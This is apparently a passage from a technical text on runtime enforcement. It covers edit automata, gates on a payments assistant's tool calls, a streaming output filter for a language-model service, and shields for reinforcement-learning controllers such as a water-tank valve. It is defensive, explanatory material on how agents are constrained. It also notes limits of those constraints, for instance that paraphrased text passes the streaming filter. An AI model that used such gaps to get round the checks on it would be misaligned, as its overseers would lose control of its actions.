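Predictability rules out the constructed automaton's behaviour here, but doesn't determine which of the other two outputs is better. Predictability also depends on how we measure the distance between runs. A sudden change in output is sometimes right. If the stray action were a login to an account with full control of the machine, the operator might well want to block everything after it.

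In *Corrective Enforcement of Security Policies*, Khoury and Tawbi (2011) argue that an enforcer's power to transform runs needs limits. They rank runs in a partial order, where some pairs may not be comparable, and require the output to be valid and to rank at least as high as the input. If the market ranks runs by the completed deals they contain, the enforcer has to keep the purchase of two apples in take(1); browse; pay(2); take(2).

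The order is separate from the policy, so two operators with the same policy can want different repairs. Taleb and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that users must eventually give up any resource they acquire. An enforcer can take a resource from one user and give it to another. One operator may want users to get equal shares, while another may want to keep idle time low.

An order that only sets a minimum still permits surprising additions. An enforcer could sell the buyer an extra fifty apples and still satisfy the market order above, because the output would contain every deal in the input and one more. *Equivalence-preserving corrective enforcement of security properties* (Khoury and Tawbi, 2015) uses a tighter constraint, under which the output must be equivalent to the input even if the input is invalid. If runs are equivalent when they contain the same completed deals, the enforcer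 may drop the unpaid apple but may not add or remove a sale.

In the earlier theory, Ligatti and colleagues required that no valid run be equivalent to an invalid one. But here every invalid run must have a valid equivalent, because otherwise the enforcer has nothing it is allowed to output.

Taleb and colleagues describe another approach, by Drábik and colleagues, in which each of the enforcer's actions has a cost and the enforcer looks for the best total. Suppose that dropping an action costs 1 and inserting a payment costs 3. For take(1); browse; pay(2); take(2), the enforcer can drop take(1) for 1, insert pay(1) for 3, or drop everything for 4, so it drops take(1) and the buyer doesn't get the unpaid apple. If inserting a payment cost only 0.5, the enforcer would insert pay(1) and charge the buyer instead. Taleb and colleagues object that a fixed cost per action is too rigid, since the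 value of a repair can depend on its context.

### A flaw in the theory or a gap in the policy?

Bielova and Massacci blame the theory. They call bad runs "the practical case", and nobody would install an enforcer if every run were good. A proof of soundness and preservation therefore leaves out much of what a firm choosing an enforcer wants to know.

The theory's defenders can reply that it was meant to establish which policies an enforcer can guarantee. Those results remain true even if one possible enforcer is crude, and engineers can still build a better one. On this view, the missing information belongs in the policy. A shop has to decide whether to warn a thief, charge the thief or refuse all further business, and that decision can't be derived from a theorem. The unclear row in the table supports this view, because the problem there comes from an incomplete description of the market.

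Some later work deliberately cuts off the rest of a bad run. In *Predictive Runtime Enforcement*, Pinisetty, Preoteasa and colleagues require the output to be a prefix of the input and the enforcer to release actions as soon as it can. Under this definition, an enforcer with no advance knowledge of the buyer should output nothing for take(1); browse; pay(2); take(2). The requirement suits data that must stay in order, and it makes clear what happens to a bad run.

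But the shop can't write its preferred repair into the policy, even though it has to make that choice, because a policy in the original theory is only a set of allowed traces. To prevent the enforcer from dropping everything, the shop would have to forbid the empty run, but no enforcer can avoid an empty run if the buyer never acts. The shop can't forbid take(50); pay(50) either, since some customers want fifty apples. Whether these outputs are wrong depends on what the buyer proposed, and a set of executed traces doesn't record that.

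The pipeline that Taleb and colleagues built provides a place. One component generates the edits that the enforcer is allowed to make, another discards the results that violate the policy, and a third ranks what remains and picks the best. Suppose the enforcer may only drop actions. From take(1); browse; pay(2); take(2) it can produce 16 runs, counting the original and the empty run. Only four are valid:

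- the empty run
- browse
- pay(2); take(2)
- browse; pay(2); take(2)

A shop that ranks runs first by completed deals and then by how many actions they keep gets the last of these. A shop that wants to punish thieves can instead rank the empty run highest whenever the buyer has tried to take an unpaid apple. Both shops use the same policy and allow the same edits.

Ranking is harder when the enforcer has to choose before the run is over. After pay(1); browse; pay(2), it should drop pay(1) if the buyer is about to take two apples, and pay(2) if the buyer is about to take one. In the market, the enforcer can hold both payments until the buyer takes something.

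## A payments assistant: when actions cannot be held back or undone

An enforcer can hold back an apple until the buyer pays, but many of a real assistant's actions can't be delayed, and some can't be undone. Ray builds a theory for this situation around an assistant with two tools, `send_email(to, body)` and `transfer(to, amount)`. The enforcer must decide what to do with each call before the assistant makes the next one, and any payment it lets through is final.

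A simple rule illustrates what the enforcer loses: every pay action must eventually be followed by a confirm action, such as an entry in the firm's accounts. An edit automaton can enforce this rule by suppressing the payment, recording it, and executing it only when the assistant proposes the confirm.

The rule is a renewal property, so the theorem from the apple market applies. One confirm settles all the payments before it, so the run is valid at every confirm, even if payments overlap. If each payment needed its own confirm, overlapping payments would cause the same problem as the two open resources did earlier.

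### Two runs that begin with the same payment

Ray's enforcer, called a gate, looks at the actions executed so far and the proposed action, then allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another. A blocked action has no effect on the world, and the assistant carries on. The gate cannot store an action and execute it later. Ray also uses the strict test of preservation, so the gate must pass each action of a valid run unchanged as soon as the assistant proposes it.

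No gate can enforce the rule about payments. To see why, compare two runs:

- **Run A:** pay, confirm, then read emails forever.
- **Run B:** pay, then read emails forever without confirming.

The proof goes as follows.

1. When the assistant proposes the payment, the gate has the same information in both runs, so it makes the same decision in both.
2. Run A obeys the rule, so the gate must let the payment through. Blocking it would break preservation, and so would replacing it with an action that has a different meaning. Replacing it with an equivalent payment makes no difference, because the money still leaves.
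3. The payment therefore goes through in run B as well, and the gate can't take it back.
4. The gate might try to rescue run B by replacing one of the later reads with a confirm. But the assistant might be about to confirm anyway, in which case the run is valid and the gate must leave it alone. This is as true after a million reads as after one, so the gate can never step in.
5. Run B therefore takes effect exactly as proposed, with a payment and no confirm, and the gate is not sound.

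Ray's short proof relies on the third step, that nobody can retract the payment. The fourth step comes from the proof of Ray's general theorem. It matters because a gate that can substitute actions could otherwise supply the missing confirm itself.

Random decisions don't help either, if the gate must preserve valid runs with certainty. Such a gate must allow each step of run B with probability one, so it allows the whole run with probability one. A gate that may occasionally spoil a valid run can do better. Suppose it replaces each read after an unconfirmed payment with a confirm, with probability 1%. Run B then eventually gets its confirm with probability one. But an honest assistant that reads five emails before confirming has about a 5% chance of losing one of those reads.

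### The lockstep theorem

In 2003, Ligatti and colleagues proved that editing has no advantage over stopping if the enforcer must work in lockstep with the agent, and Ray's result matches theirs. Their proof covers truncation, suppression, insertion and edit automata. If the agent may propose any finite sequence of actions, all four types can enforce exactly the safety properties when working in lockstep.

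The proof extends the argument about the first apple to any policy. If a finite run breaks the policy, the enforcer must change it, because the agent may stop there. If that run has a valid continuation, the enforcer must leave the run unchanged. It can't do both, so no invalid run can have a valid continuation, and the policy is a safety property.

Dropping, inserting and replacing an action spoil the valid continuation equally. In the payments example, the stretch of actions in question is the single action `pay`.

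Runs go on forever in Ray's model, unlike in the 2003 model, where an assistant that pays and stops has broken the rule at a definite point. No finite part of run B proves a violation in Ray's model, so the contradiction appears only once the gate has allowed the entire infinite run. In both models, however, safety properties are the limit of what can be enforced.

A designer can get around the limit by changing the system or the rule. If the payment software automatically adds a confirm to every payment, the gate can let payments through without risk. The designer can instead change the rule to require approval before each payment. This new rule is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it by blocking unapproved payments.

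A deadline is less reliable. If a confirm must come within ten actions of the payment, the rule is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it by blocking anything other than a confirm as the tenth action. But if the assistant never confirms, the gate blocks everything from then on and the payment stays unconfirmed. Formally, this isn't a violation, because Ray counts a run as safe unless some finite part of it is enough to establish a violation. A gate that can substitute actions does better if it can issue a confirm itself. When the proposed tenth action isn't a confirm, the gate can execute a confirm in its place, because the proposed run is already certain to break the rule and preservation no longer applies.

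### Rules about recipients and amounts

Real tool calls carry data. A transfer of £300 to Ana is a different action from a transfer of £301 to Ana or £300 to Ben, so the assistant has infinitely many possible actions. One of Ray's rules limits the total that the assistant may send to any recipient in one day. With a limit of £500, the gate makes these decisions:

| Proposed transfer | Recipient's total for the day if allowed | Decision |
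|---|---|---|
| £300 to Ana | £300 | allow |
| £400 to Ben | £400 | allow |
| £250 to Ana | £550 | block |
| £200 to Ana | £500 | allow |

The blocked transfer doesn't count towards Ana's total, because the gate bases its decisions on what it has executed, not on what the assistant has proposed.

A gate with a fixed number of states can't enforce this rule for an unlimited number of recipients. Ray therefore keeps the finite set of states and adds a fixed number of registers, which each store one piece of data (such as the logged-in user's name), and a separate counter for each key. For the daily limit, a key is a recipient together with a date. The keys are new each day, so the gate never has to reset a counter, but it needs a trustworthy clock to supply the date.

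By Ray's theorem, a gate of this kind can enforce a policy that allows at least one run if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate's memory is rich enough to recognise which finite runs still have a valid continuation. The gate then blocks any action that would leave the run without a valid continuation. The limit on what a gate can guarantee is therefore the same when data is involved, though the data determines how much the gate has to remember.

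The theorem takes the judge's verdicts, such as whether an email contains personal data, as correct.

More memory also makes a rulebook harder to check before anyone uses it. If the rules can use two counters that go up, go down and can be tested for zero, they can simulate any computer program and forbid an action exactly when that program halts. No general method can then tell whether a given rulebook ever forbids anything, although the gate can still enforce it one action at a time. Ray shows that the question can be answered if counters only rise, each is compared only with fixed limits, and the counters for different keys stay separate. Analysing a single recipient is then enough to find out whether anyone could ever exceed the daily limit.

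### What substitution can save

Substitution doesn't let a gate enforce any additional rules, but it may do less damage than blocking when a checker makes a mistake. For example, a checker that looks for personal data will sometimes flag a harmless email.

If the checker wrongly flags a share α of rule-abiding actions, and each wrongful block counts as a loss of 1, the average loss per rule-abiding action is α. If the gate instead replaces each flagged action with a safe one, at a loss of at most *l*, the average loss is at most *l* × α.

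Suppose α is 0.10 and *l* is 0.3, and the assistant proposes 1,000 harmless emails. The checker flags 100 of them. Blocking all 100 causes a loss of 100 units, or 0.10 per proposed email. Saving them as drafts causes a loss of at most 30 units, or 0.03 per proposed email.

This calculation assumes that every wrongly flagged action has a safe replacement with a loss of no more than *l*. If only 60 of the 100 emails had one and the gate blocked the other 40, the total loss would be up to 58 units. *l* also depends on the circumstances. Saving an email as a draft loses little if the user checks drafts every hour, but it may be no better than a block if the email had to arrive by noon. Some replacements are worse than a block. A supplier who receives half the amount due on an invoice may record it as the full payment, and correcting that can take longer than sending the money a day late.

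The replacement must also be known to be safe. The gate can save an email as a draft without checking its contents, but to delete the personal data and send the rest, it would have to rely on the same sort of checker that has just made an error.

Ray applies the same reasoning to asking a person for a decision. The result still holds if the person always chooses a safe action, but Ray makes no claim about people who sometimes choose wrongly.

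### Events that the enforcer can see but not prevent

So far we have assumed that the enforcer can block any action it sees. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) drop this assumption in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*. They divide actions into controllable ones, which the enforcer can prevent by stopping the system, and those it can only observe. The standard example of an action it can only observe is a clock tick. Other examples are system failures and an administrator's decision to give someone a new role.

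Two rules with the same time limit show the difference:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units.
- After a request, the system must deliver within three time units.

Both are safety properties in the usual sense. An enforcer can guarantee the first by watching for failures, counting ticks and refusing logins until enough time has passed. It can't prevent failures or ticks, but it doesn't need to, because only a login can break the rule.

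The second rule resembles the earlier limit on how long anyone may wait for a resource. A clock tick breaks this rule, and the enforcer can't prevent ticks. The enforcer also can't refuse the request, because a request followed by prompt delivery is a valid run.

Basin and colleagues therefore tighten the definition of safety to require that every invalid run become irreparable at an action the enforcer can control. They prove that an enforcer that can only stop the system can guarantee a policy if and only if the policy meets this stricter definition, the policy allows the empty run, and a program can decide which finite runs still have a valid continuation. For policies that a finite automaton can describe, a program can also check in advance whether the policy is enforceable.

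Under this definition, the payments assistant's enforcer can enforce "Send nothing after the user revokes access", because it sees the revocation and controls the emails. But it can't enforce "Answer every customer within an hour", because it can't stop a clock tick from breaking that rule.

An enforcer that could write the answer itself would have more control. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* accounts for such differences by replacing the split into two groups with a lattice, which orders actions by how much control the enforcer has over them. For example, an enforcer may be able to drop a signed payment order but not produce one.

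Uncontrollable events also complicate undoing actions. Basin and colleagues consider a system that must respond to any failure by undoing its previous steps in reverse order before it continues. Suppose it performs steps 1 and 2, fails, undoes step 2, and then fails again before it can undo step 1. The second failure breaks the rule, because the system was supposed to finish undoing its steps first. An enforcer could guarantee the rule if it could prevent the second failure, but it has no control over failures.

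Some agent systems repair damage after an agent has acted. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes RAC, which records an agent's tool calls. When something goes wrong, RAC retries, looks for an alternative or compensates for what the agent has already done. For a payment, the obvious compensation is a refund.

A refund is a new action, though, and doesn't remove the payment from the trace. The firm can write a rule that accepts refunds, such as "every payment must eventually get a confirm or a refund", but a gate can't guarantee it. The confirm might always come next, so there is never a moment when the gate may issue the refund. Adding a deadline to the rule creates such a moment. Many actions have no equivalent of a refund. If the assistant emails the salary file to the wrong person, it can ask them to delete the file, but they may already have read it.

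### Agents that wait for an answer

Suppose the assistant calls `transfer` and needs the bank's reference number to confirm the payment. If an edit automaton holds the transfer until it sees the confirmation, the assistant is stuck, because the bank can't issue the number until it receives the transfer.

The original theory of edit automata leaves out the replies an agent receives to its actions, so it doesn't cover even a program that reads an input and prints it. *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) and *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results* (Ligatti and Reddy, 2010) address this by assuming that an agent always waits for a result before it continues.

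In the 2010 theory, the enforcer is a mandatory results automaton. It receives two kinds of event, actions from the agent and results from the system. It must respond to each event with exactly one of its own, either an action for the system to execute or a result for the agent. One of the examples that Ligatti and Reddy give is an enforcer that asks the user before a program shuts the computer down:

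| Event the enforcer receives | Its response |
|---|---|
| The program requests a shutdown | Tell the system to show a confirmation window |
| The user clicks "OK" | Tell the system to shut down |
| The user clicks "cancel" instead | Return an empty result to the program |

The same design works for a payment. The enforcer holds the transfer while it asks the user or looks up the account balance, and the only effect on the assistant is that the call takes longer.

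Unlike edit automata, these automata can also change the results of actions. For example, when a program asks for a list of files, the enforcer can remove the hidden files before returning the list. An enforcer for the payments assistant could remove account numbers from a bank statement in the same way.

Ligatti and Reddy place their mandatory results automata between truncation automata and edit automata in power. An edit automaton can put off deciding about an action indefinitely while it watches what the agent does next, an ability they call "normally unrealistic". A mandatory results automaton can consult others before it decides, but it must return a result for the current action before it sees the agent's next one. To find out whether the assistant will confirm a payment, it must first return a reference number, which it can get only by making the payment or by inventing a number that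 may well end up in the accounts.

Reddy nevertheless shows that enforcers of this kind can guarantee every safety property and some liveness properties. This is consistent with the lockstep theorem because the policies here can also cover the enforcer's own actions. The rule about hidden files requires the enforcer to pass on every request for a list. A trace that ends just after such a request is invalid, and it becomes valid as soon as the enforcer passes the request on. The rule is therefore not a safety property, but the enforcer can still guarantee it because it can take the missing step itself, whereas in the payments rule the assistant has to take that step.

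Many agents fall between the two models. They wait for the result of a transfer but not for the result of writing a log entry, so an enforcer could safely hold the log entry. But the enforcer would have to identify which results the agent waits for. Ligatti and Reddy suggest analysing the agent's code in advance, though they warn that this could get complicated. The analysis is even harder for a language model, because its next step isn't written in code.

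### Text that can wait

Holding actions back works well for text sent to a reader. Language-model services usually send an answer in small chunks while the model is still writing it. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a filter that checks each chunk before releasing it. The model doesn't need a reply from the reader between chunks, and a millisecond's delay doesn't change how a chunk reads.

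Each of the filter's rules names two patterns and forbids text that contains both. In Frost's example, the patterns are the whole words "color" and "shape":

| New chunk | Text so far | Contains "color"? | Contains "shape"? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | color | yes, for now | no | release |
| "s " | colors | no | no | release |
| "color " | colors color | yes | no | release |
| "shape" | colors color shape | yes | yes, for now | withhold and stop |

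The first chunk matches on "color", but the next chunk turns the word into "colors" and cancels the match. The filter therefore has to distinguish matches that later text might cancel from permanent ones.

Frost's filter remembers partial matches instead of rescanning the whole text after every chunk. Frost proves that both methods make the same decision at every chunk, and tests on about 202,000 cases in two programming languages found no disagreement. Frost's company develops the assistant that uses the filter.

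The last row of the table shows a weakness in the filter. The model might have been about to write "shapes", which the rule permits and the filter would have released if it had arrived as a single chunk. The same text can therefore pass or fail depending on where the chunks break. An editing enforcer could avoid this by holding the last word until it sees the next character or the end of the answer. Frost's filter instead treats the text as final at the end of each chunk. This makes the rule a safety property, so stopping the stream is enough to enforce it.

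The proof covers only the listed patterns, so a paraphrase of a forbidden text passes the filter. The reader has also already seen "colors color" by the time the filter stops the stream.

### What delay costs

The delay in Frost's filter is tiny. These are the median total times for checking an answer of 16,384 characters on one machine:

| Characters per chunk | Remembering partial matches | Scanning everything again |
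|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.8 ms | 769.5 ms |
| 64 | 30.2 ms | 96.6 ms |
| 512 | 29.4 ms | 12.4 ms |

With chunks of 64 characters, the first method adds about a tenth of a millisecond per chunk. Scanning everything again is faster when the chunks are large, because the filter scans the text only 32 times. Frost mentions another filter, SentGuard, that holds text until a sentence is complete so that a trained classifier can judge it. The reader waits longer, but the classifier has more context than half a sentence would provide.

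Holding payments causes far more problems. Suppose the assistant pays ten suppliers during the day and enters a single confirm in the evening. The edit automaton executes all ten payments then, including one that was due at noon. If the order of actions matters, it must also hold every email that the assistant sends in between. The assistant chose the amount of a payment from the morning's figures, but by the time the automaton releases it, the exchange rate may have moved or the account may be empty.

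Held payments can also interfere with other rules. Suppose the daily limit is £500, the assistant proposes two payments of £300 to Ana, and the enforcer holds both until a confirm arrives. If the enforcer counts only executed payments, each is within the limit, but releasing both would exceed it. The enforcer can avoid this by counting each payment as soon as the hold begins. But if the assistant then abandons the first payment without notifying the enforcer, the £300 still counts against the limit, and the enforcer will refuse the second payment even though Ana has received nothing.

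## A water tank controller: computing the replacement action in advance

With many machines, as with the circuits described earlier, an enforcer cannot wait or halt. The level in a water tank, for example, keeps changing while the enforcer waits, and a valve left as it is may flood the tank or let it run dry. The enforcer has to replace a bad action early enough for the replacement to work. Alshiekh and colleagues show how software can compute these replacements before the machine starts, using a hot-water tank as one example.

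The tank holds 100 litres. Every second, the controller sets the inlet valve to open or closed. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and a closed valve lets in nothing. Between 0 and 1 litres a second flow out. The controller tries to save energy, and it learns by trial and error which water levels cost least to heat. The shield ignores energy and enforces two rules:

- The level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres.
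- After each switch, the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds, which limits wear.

### Where the limits of 93 and 4 come from

The finished shield never lets the controller open the valve when the level is above 93, or close it when the level is below 4. Both limits follow from the worst that can happen in three seconds, counting in whole litres:

| Controller's choice | Worst case each second | Level after three seconds | Result |
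|---|---|---|---|
| Open at 93 | 2 in, 0 out | 99 | safe |
| Open at 94 | 2 in, 0 out | 100 | too full |
| Close at 4 | 0 in, 1 out | 1 | safe |
| Close at 3 | 0 in, 1 out | 0 | dry |

After three seconds, the controller may switch the valve again. If the tank holds 99 litres, closing the valve stops the level from rising. If it holds 1 litre, opening the valve stops the level from falling, because at least 1 litre a second then flows in and at most 1 litre a second flows out.

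An enforcer that looked only one second ahead would let the controller open the valve at a level of 97, since the level can't pass 99 within a second. But the valve must then stay open for two more seconds, and the tank may overflow. The enforcer can observe the flow of water but not prevent it, like the clock ticks in Basin and colleagues' theory, so it has to step in while the controller's choice can still prevent an overflow.

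### Turning the tank into a game

For a tank this simple, an engineer could work out the limits by hand. Synthesis software finds them automatically in five steps, and the same method works for rules and machines that are much harder to analyse.

**1. The rules become an automaton.** The engineer writes the rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. One part of the formula is G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)), where G means "at every moment" and each X means "one second later". Under this rule, if the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must stay closed for the next two seconds. Software translates the whole formula into an automaton that tracks the valve's recent settings and enters an error state when the controller breaks a rule.

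**2. Describe the environment.** A second automaton, the abstraction, describes how the water level can change. With the valve open, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres a second, and with the valve closed, it falls by 0 to 1. The abstraction leaves out the heater because the rules don't depend on energy. It must include everything that can happen in the real tank, but it may also include things that never happen there.

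**3. Combine the two into a game.** Each state of the game pairs a state of the rule automaton with a state of the abstraction. The players are the environment, which picks any water level the abstraction allows, and the system, which opens or closes the valve. The system loses if the game reaches the error state. The tank's game has 602 states, roughly six valve histories for each of about a hundred levels.

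**4. Find the winning region.** These are the states from which the system can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does. The software starts with the error state and works backwards, removing every state from which the environment can force the game into a state already removed. At the top of the tank, it removes:

- any state with a level of 100
- a level of 98 or more, if the valve must stay open for one more second
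- a level of 96 or more, if the valve must stay open for two more seconds

The state with the water at level 94 and the valve closed stays in the winning region, because the controller can leave the valve closed. Opening it could lead to level 96 with two more seconds before the valve can close, a state the software has removed.

**5. Build the shield.** The shield passes the proposed action if that action is certain to keep the game in the winning region. Otherwise, it executes a fixed alternative that is certain to do so. It then updates its state using the executed action. Alshiekh and colleagues call this a post-posed shield, because it acts after the controller has chosen. A preemptive shield uses the same winning region to give the controller a list of safe actions before it chooses.

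The synthesis took less than a second.

### Why the shield is correct and interferes as little as possible

The proof of correctness goes state by state. The game starts in the winning region, and every state in that region has at least one action that keeps the game inside it. The shield always executes such an action, so the game never leaves the region and never reaches the error state, which lies outside it.

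Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only when necessary. A blocked action could take the game out of the winning region, and from there the environment can force a violation in a finite number of steps. The real tank might be one in which everything the abstraction allows has some chance of happening, since such a tank is consistent with all the shield has observed. In that tank, letting the action through would create some chance of breaking the rule, whatever the controller did later. Any shield that guarantees the rule for every tank fitting the abstraction must therefore block the action.

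The shield interferes as little as possible only relative to the abstraction. If the real valve never lets in more than 1.5 litres a second, opening it at a level of 95 is harmless, because the level can't pass 99.5 in three seconds, but the shield still blocks it. A more precise abstraction would give the controller more freedom, but the engineer would have to be sure of the lower figure.

### A leak that the model leaves out

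A more serious error is to leave something the real tank does out of the abstraction. Suppose a crack doubles the maximum outflow to 2 litres a second. The shield still lets the controller close the valve at level 4. The level can then drop to 2 after one second and to 0 after two, while the rule about wear keeps the valve closed.

Raising the limit from 4 to 7 isn't enough, even though it allows for the 6 litres the tank can now lose in three seconds. If the level falls to 1 and the valve opens, only 1 litre a second may come in while 2 flow out, and the tank is dry a second later. Even a nearly full tank with its valve always open can drain at a litre a second. The winning region for the leaking tank is therefore empty, and software with an accurate model would report that no shield exists. The engineers would have to change the tank, for example by fitting a pump that delivers exactly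 2 litres a second, which would make 7 the right limit.

The original shield also responds badly when the leak becomes visible. The abstraction rules out a drop of 2 litres in a second. When one occurs, Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as won from then on and call this state "paradise", because a shield only has to work in environments that match its model. Every action in paradise leads back to paradise, which belongs to the winning region. So once a shield built exactly this way detects the leak, it passes every action the controller proposes. An operator would do better to treat entering paradise as an alarm.

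### Limiting the risk instead of excluding it

The leaking tank might still be good enough in practice. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of the tank with known probabilities. When the valve is open, the inflow is equally likely to be 1 or 2 litres, and the outflow is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Even if a leak doubles the outflow to 0 or 2, an open valve adds half a litre a second on average. A long run of low inflow and high outflow could empty a half-full tank, but this is unlikely over a short period.

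Probabilities also describe the upper limit in more detail for the tank without a leak. The table shows the chance that the level reaches 100 before the controller may close the valve again.

| Level when the valve opens | Chance of reaching 100 |
|---|---|
| 93 | 0 |
| 94 | 1 in 64 (1.6%) |
| 95 | 7 in 64 (10.9%) |
| 96 | 22 in 64 (34.4%) |

The shield described so far treats the last three rows alike. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) introduced a shield that blocks an action if its risk exceeds that of the safest available action by more than a set threshold. With a threshold of two percentage points, the controller could open the valve at 94 but not at 95. If every action is risky, as in the leaking tank, this shield can still choose the least risky one.

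But a threshold for each action doesn't limit the total risk. If the controller opens the valve at 94 a hundred separate times, the chance of at least one overflow is about 79%, even though the shield approved every opening.

Engineers would prefer a shield that keeps the total risk below a limit and never interferes with a controller that already does so. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always do both. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to outcomes with fixed probabilities.) In the paper's counterexample, a coin toss sends an agent to room A or room B. Each room has a safe door and a door that leads to certain disaster, and the total risk must not exceed 50%.

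- An agent that would take the bad door only in room A has a risk of 50%, so the shield must allow the bad door in A.
- An agent that would take the bad door only in room B also has a risk of 50%, so the shield must allow the bad door in B.
- An agent that would take the bad door in both rooms then gets through every time, with a risk of 100%.

The shield can't distinguish these agents because its input is only what the agent does in one room. As with secrecy, you can't tell from a single run whether an agent stays within a limit on total risk.

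A shield can deal with this by making an assumption about the other room. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have taken the safest action there, so it allows both bad doors and may exceed the limit. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst and blocks both. A shield can also commit in advance, for example by allowing the bad door in A and blocking it in B, though the choice of room is arbitrary. This keeps the total at 50%. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated, meaning that it can't allow anything more without breaking the limit.

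Their software approaches a saturated shield gradually. It takes choices that agents have made and allows each one if the total risk stays within the limit. It can do this in advance from logs or learn during operation. During operation, it blocks a new choice the first time and may allow it from the next run onwards. If it allowed new choices during a run, it would allow the bad door in A whenever the coin sent the agent there and the bad door in B otherwise, so the risk would be 100% again.

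One of the experiments simulated a delivery drone whose controller ignored safety, with a limit of 20% on the risk of reaching a bad state such as a crash:

| Shield | Risk | Share of choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| No risk allowed | 0% | 20.7% |
| Threshold for each action | 24.0% | about 100% |
| Total limit, learned during operation | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Total limit, built from logs | 20.0% | 65.6% |

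In this experiment, the threshold for each action did not affect the risk. The shields with a total limit stayed within it and blocked far fewer choices than the shield that allowed no risk.

### Shields for machines that nobody has modelled

All these guarantees need a model of the machine, and often nobody has one. Waga and colleagues build the model while the controller trains. Their software records what happens, treats situations with similar consequences as the same, and regularly recomputes the shield. The shield blocks an action only when there is evidence against it, because otherwise the controller could never explore. It guarantees safety once the learned model covers everything the machine can do, but the controller may break the rules before then. In a simulated car race, the car spun off the road in about 77% fewer training episodes with this shield than without one. The shield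 added at most about two and a half hours of computing time.

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, use a simpler method. Their shield keeps a list of catastrophic mistakes and prevents any agent that shares the list from repeating them, so each mistake has to happen once before the shield can block it. It can also be hard to identify the action that caused the harm. When the tank overflows, the controller's last action was to leave the valve open, but the rule about wear required that. The mistake was to open the valve, up to three seconds earlier. Shperberg and colleagues assume that something, such as a simulator or an accident investigator, can trace the harm back to the action that caused it.

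Two papers present methods that start from partial knowledge and track how uncertain it is. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses sampled transitions to estimate a range for each unknown probability. The ranges contain the true values with a chosen level of confidence, and the shield must be safe for every value within them. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the engineer knows which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. Its shield may be strict at first and becomes more permissive as the estimates improve.

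With more data, the shield can allow the controller more actions. Opening the valve at 94 leads to an unsafe level only if the water rises by 2 litres in each of three seconds, and the true chance of such a rise in any one second is 25%. Suppose the shield accepts a risk of up to 2%. If the water rises by 2 litres in 25 of 100 observed seconds, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for that chance runs up to about 33.5%. The shield must therefore allow for a risk of 0.335³, or about 3.8%, so it keeps the valve closed. If the rise occurs in 2,500 of 10,000 seconds, the interval runs up to about 25.9%, which puts the risk at no more than about 1.7%, and the shield allows the controller to open the valve.

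### When the game is too large to solve

A computer can easily handle the tank's 602 states, but the number of states grows quickly as engineers add rules. Bloem and colleagues timed their method on rules for a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which part of a chip may send data. The simplest rule took 0.1 seconds. One combination of rules, whose automaton had 18 states, took about four minutes, and another with 17 states hadn't finished after an hour. In the worst case, the method's running time grows exponentially with the size of the rule automaton.

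One remedy is to model only what affects safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* analysed fragments at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full models. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) divides a problem into linked parts that computers can work on in parallel.

Using a finished shield is usually fast. Even the shield that learned during operation answered about 900 queries a second on Heck and colleagues' largest model, which had about 87,000 states.

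Other enforcers use model predictive shielding, which avoids solving the whole game by checking at each step that a backup plan would still work. For the tank, the shield would simulate opening the valve for three seconds and then closing it. If the level stayed below 100 in the worst case, the shield would let the valve open. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that this approach still needs a description of the safe states that the backup plan must reach.

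Recent versions learn some of the parts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns how the machine moves, but assumes that the engineer supplies a simple backup controller and a region where that controller is safe. *RECREG* (2026) also trains the backup controller, alongside the one that does the task. The safety of its shield depends on an estimate of how well the learned backup works.

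### Choosing among several safe replacements

The tank's controller has only two actions, so when one is unsafe, the shield must execute the other. Most machines have more actions, and a poor replacement can cause trouble later even if it is safe.

Bloem and colleagues' traffic lights are an example. Besides the rules described earlier, the green light may not jump from one road to the other without both lights being red in between. In a test, the farm road was green when a faulty controller tried to give green to the highway directly. The shield had two safe options:

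- Show red on both roads. The controller's next output, green for the highway, is then allowed, and the correction lasts one step.
- Keep the farm road green. The controller's next output again breaks the rule, and the shield has to make a second correction.

The shield chose red on both roads. Bloem and colleagues call a shield *k*-stabilizing if it may deviate from the controller for at most *k* steps in a row after a violation. Their software first looks for a shield with *k* = 1, then tries 2, and so on. This guarantee holds only if violations are rare. If the controller makes another mistake during the correction, the shield enters a fail-safe mode in which it still enforces the rules but no longer tries to keep its changes small.

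For some rules, no value of *k* works. Suppose a device must run in mode A forever or in mode B forever, and its first output is an invalid mixture of the two. The shield has to pick a mode, and if the device then runs in the other one, the shield must correct every output from then on. Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Admissible Shields*, met this problem when planning missions for unmanned aircraft. Where no fixed limit can be guaranteed, their shields choose corrections that let the system recover as soon as possible if it cooperates. They can also handle further mistakes during the recovery.

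A shield can also use predictions to choose a replacement that helps with the task. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux tested this in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) on a simulated robot that had learned the shortest route across a small grid. They then blocked the route with new obstacles. A simple shield that replaced every unsafe move with "stop" prevented a collision, but the robot stayed in front of the obstacle forever.

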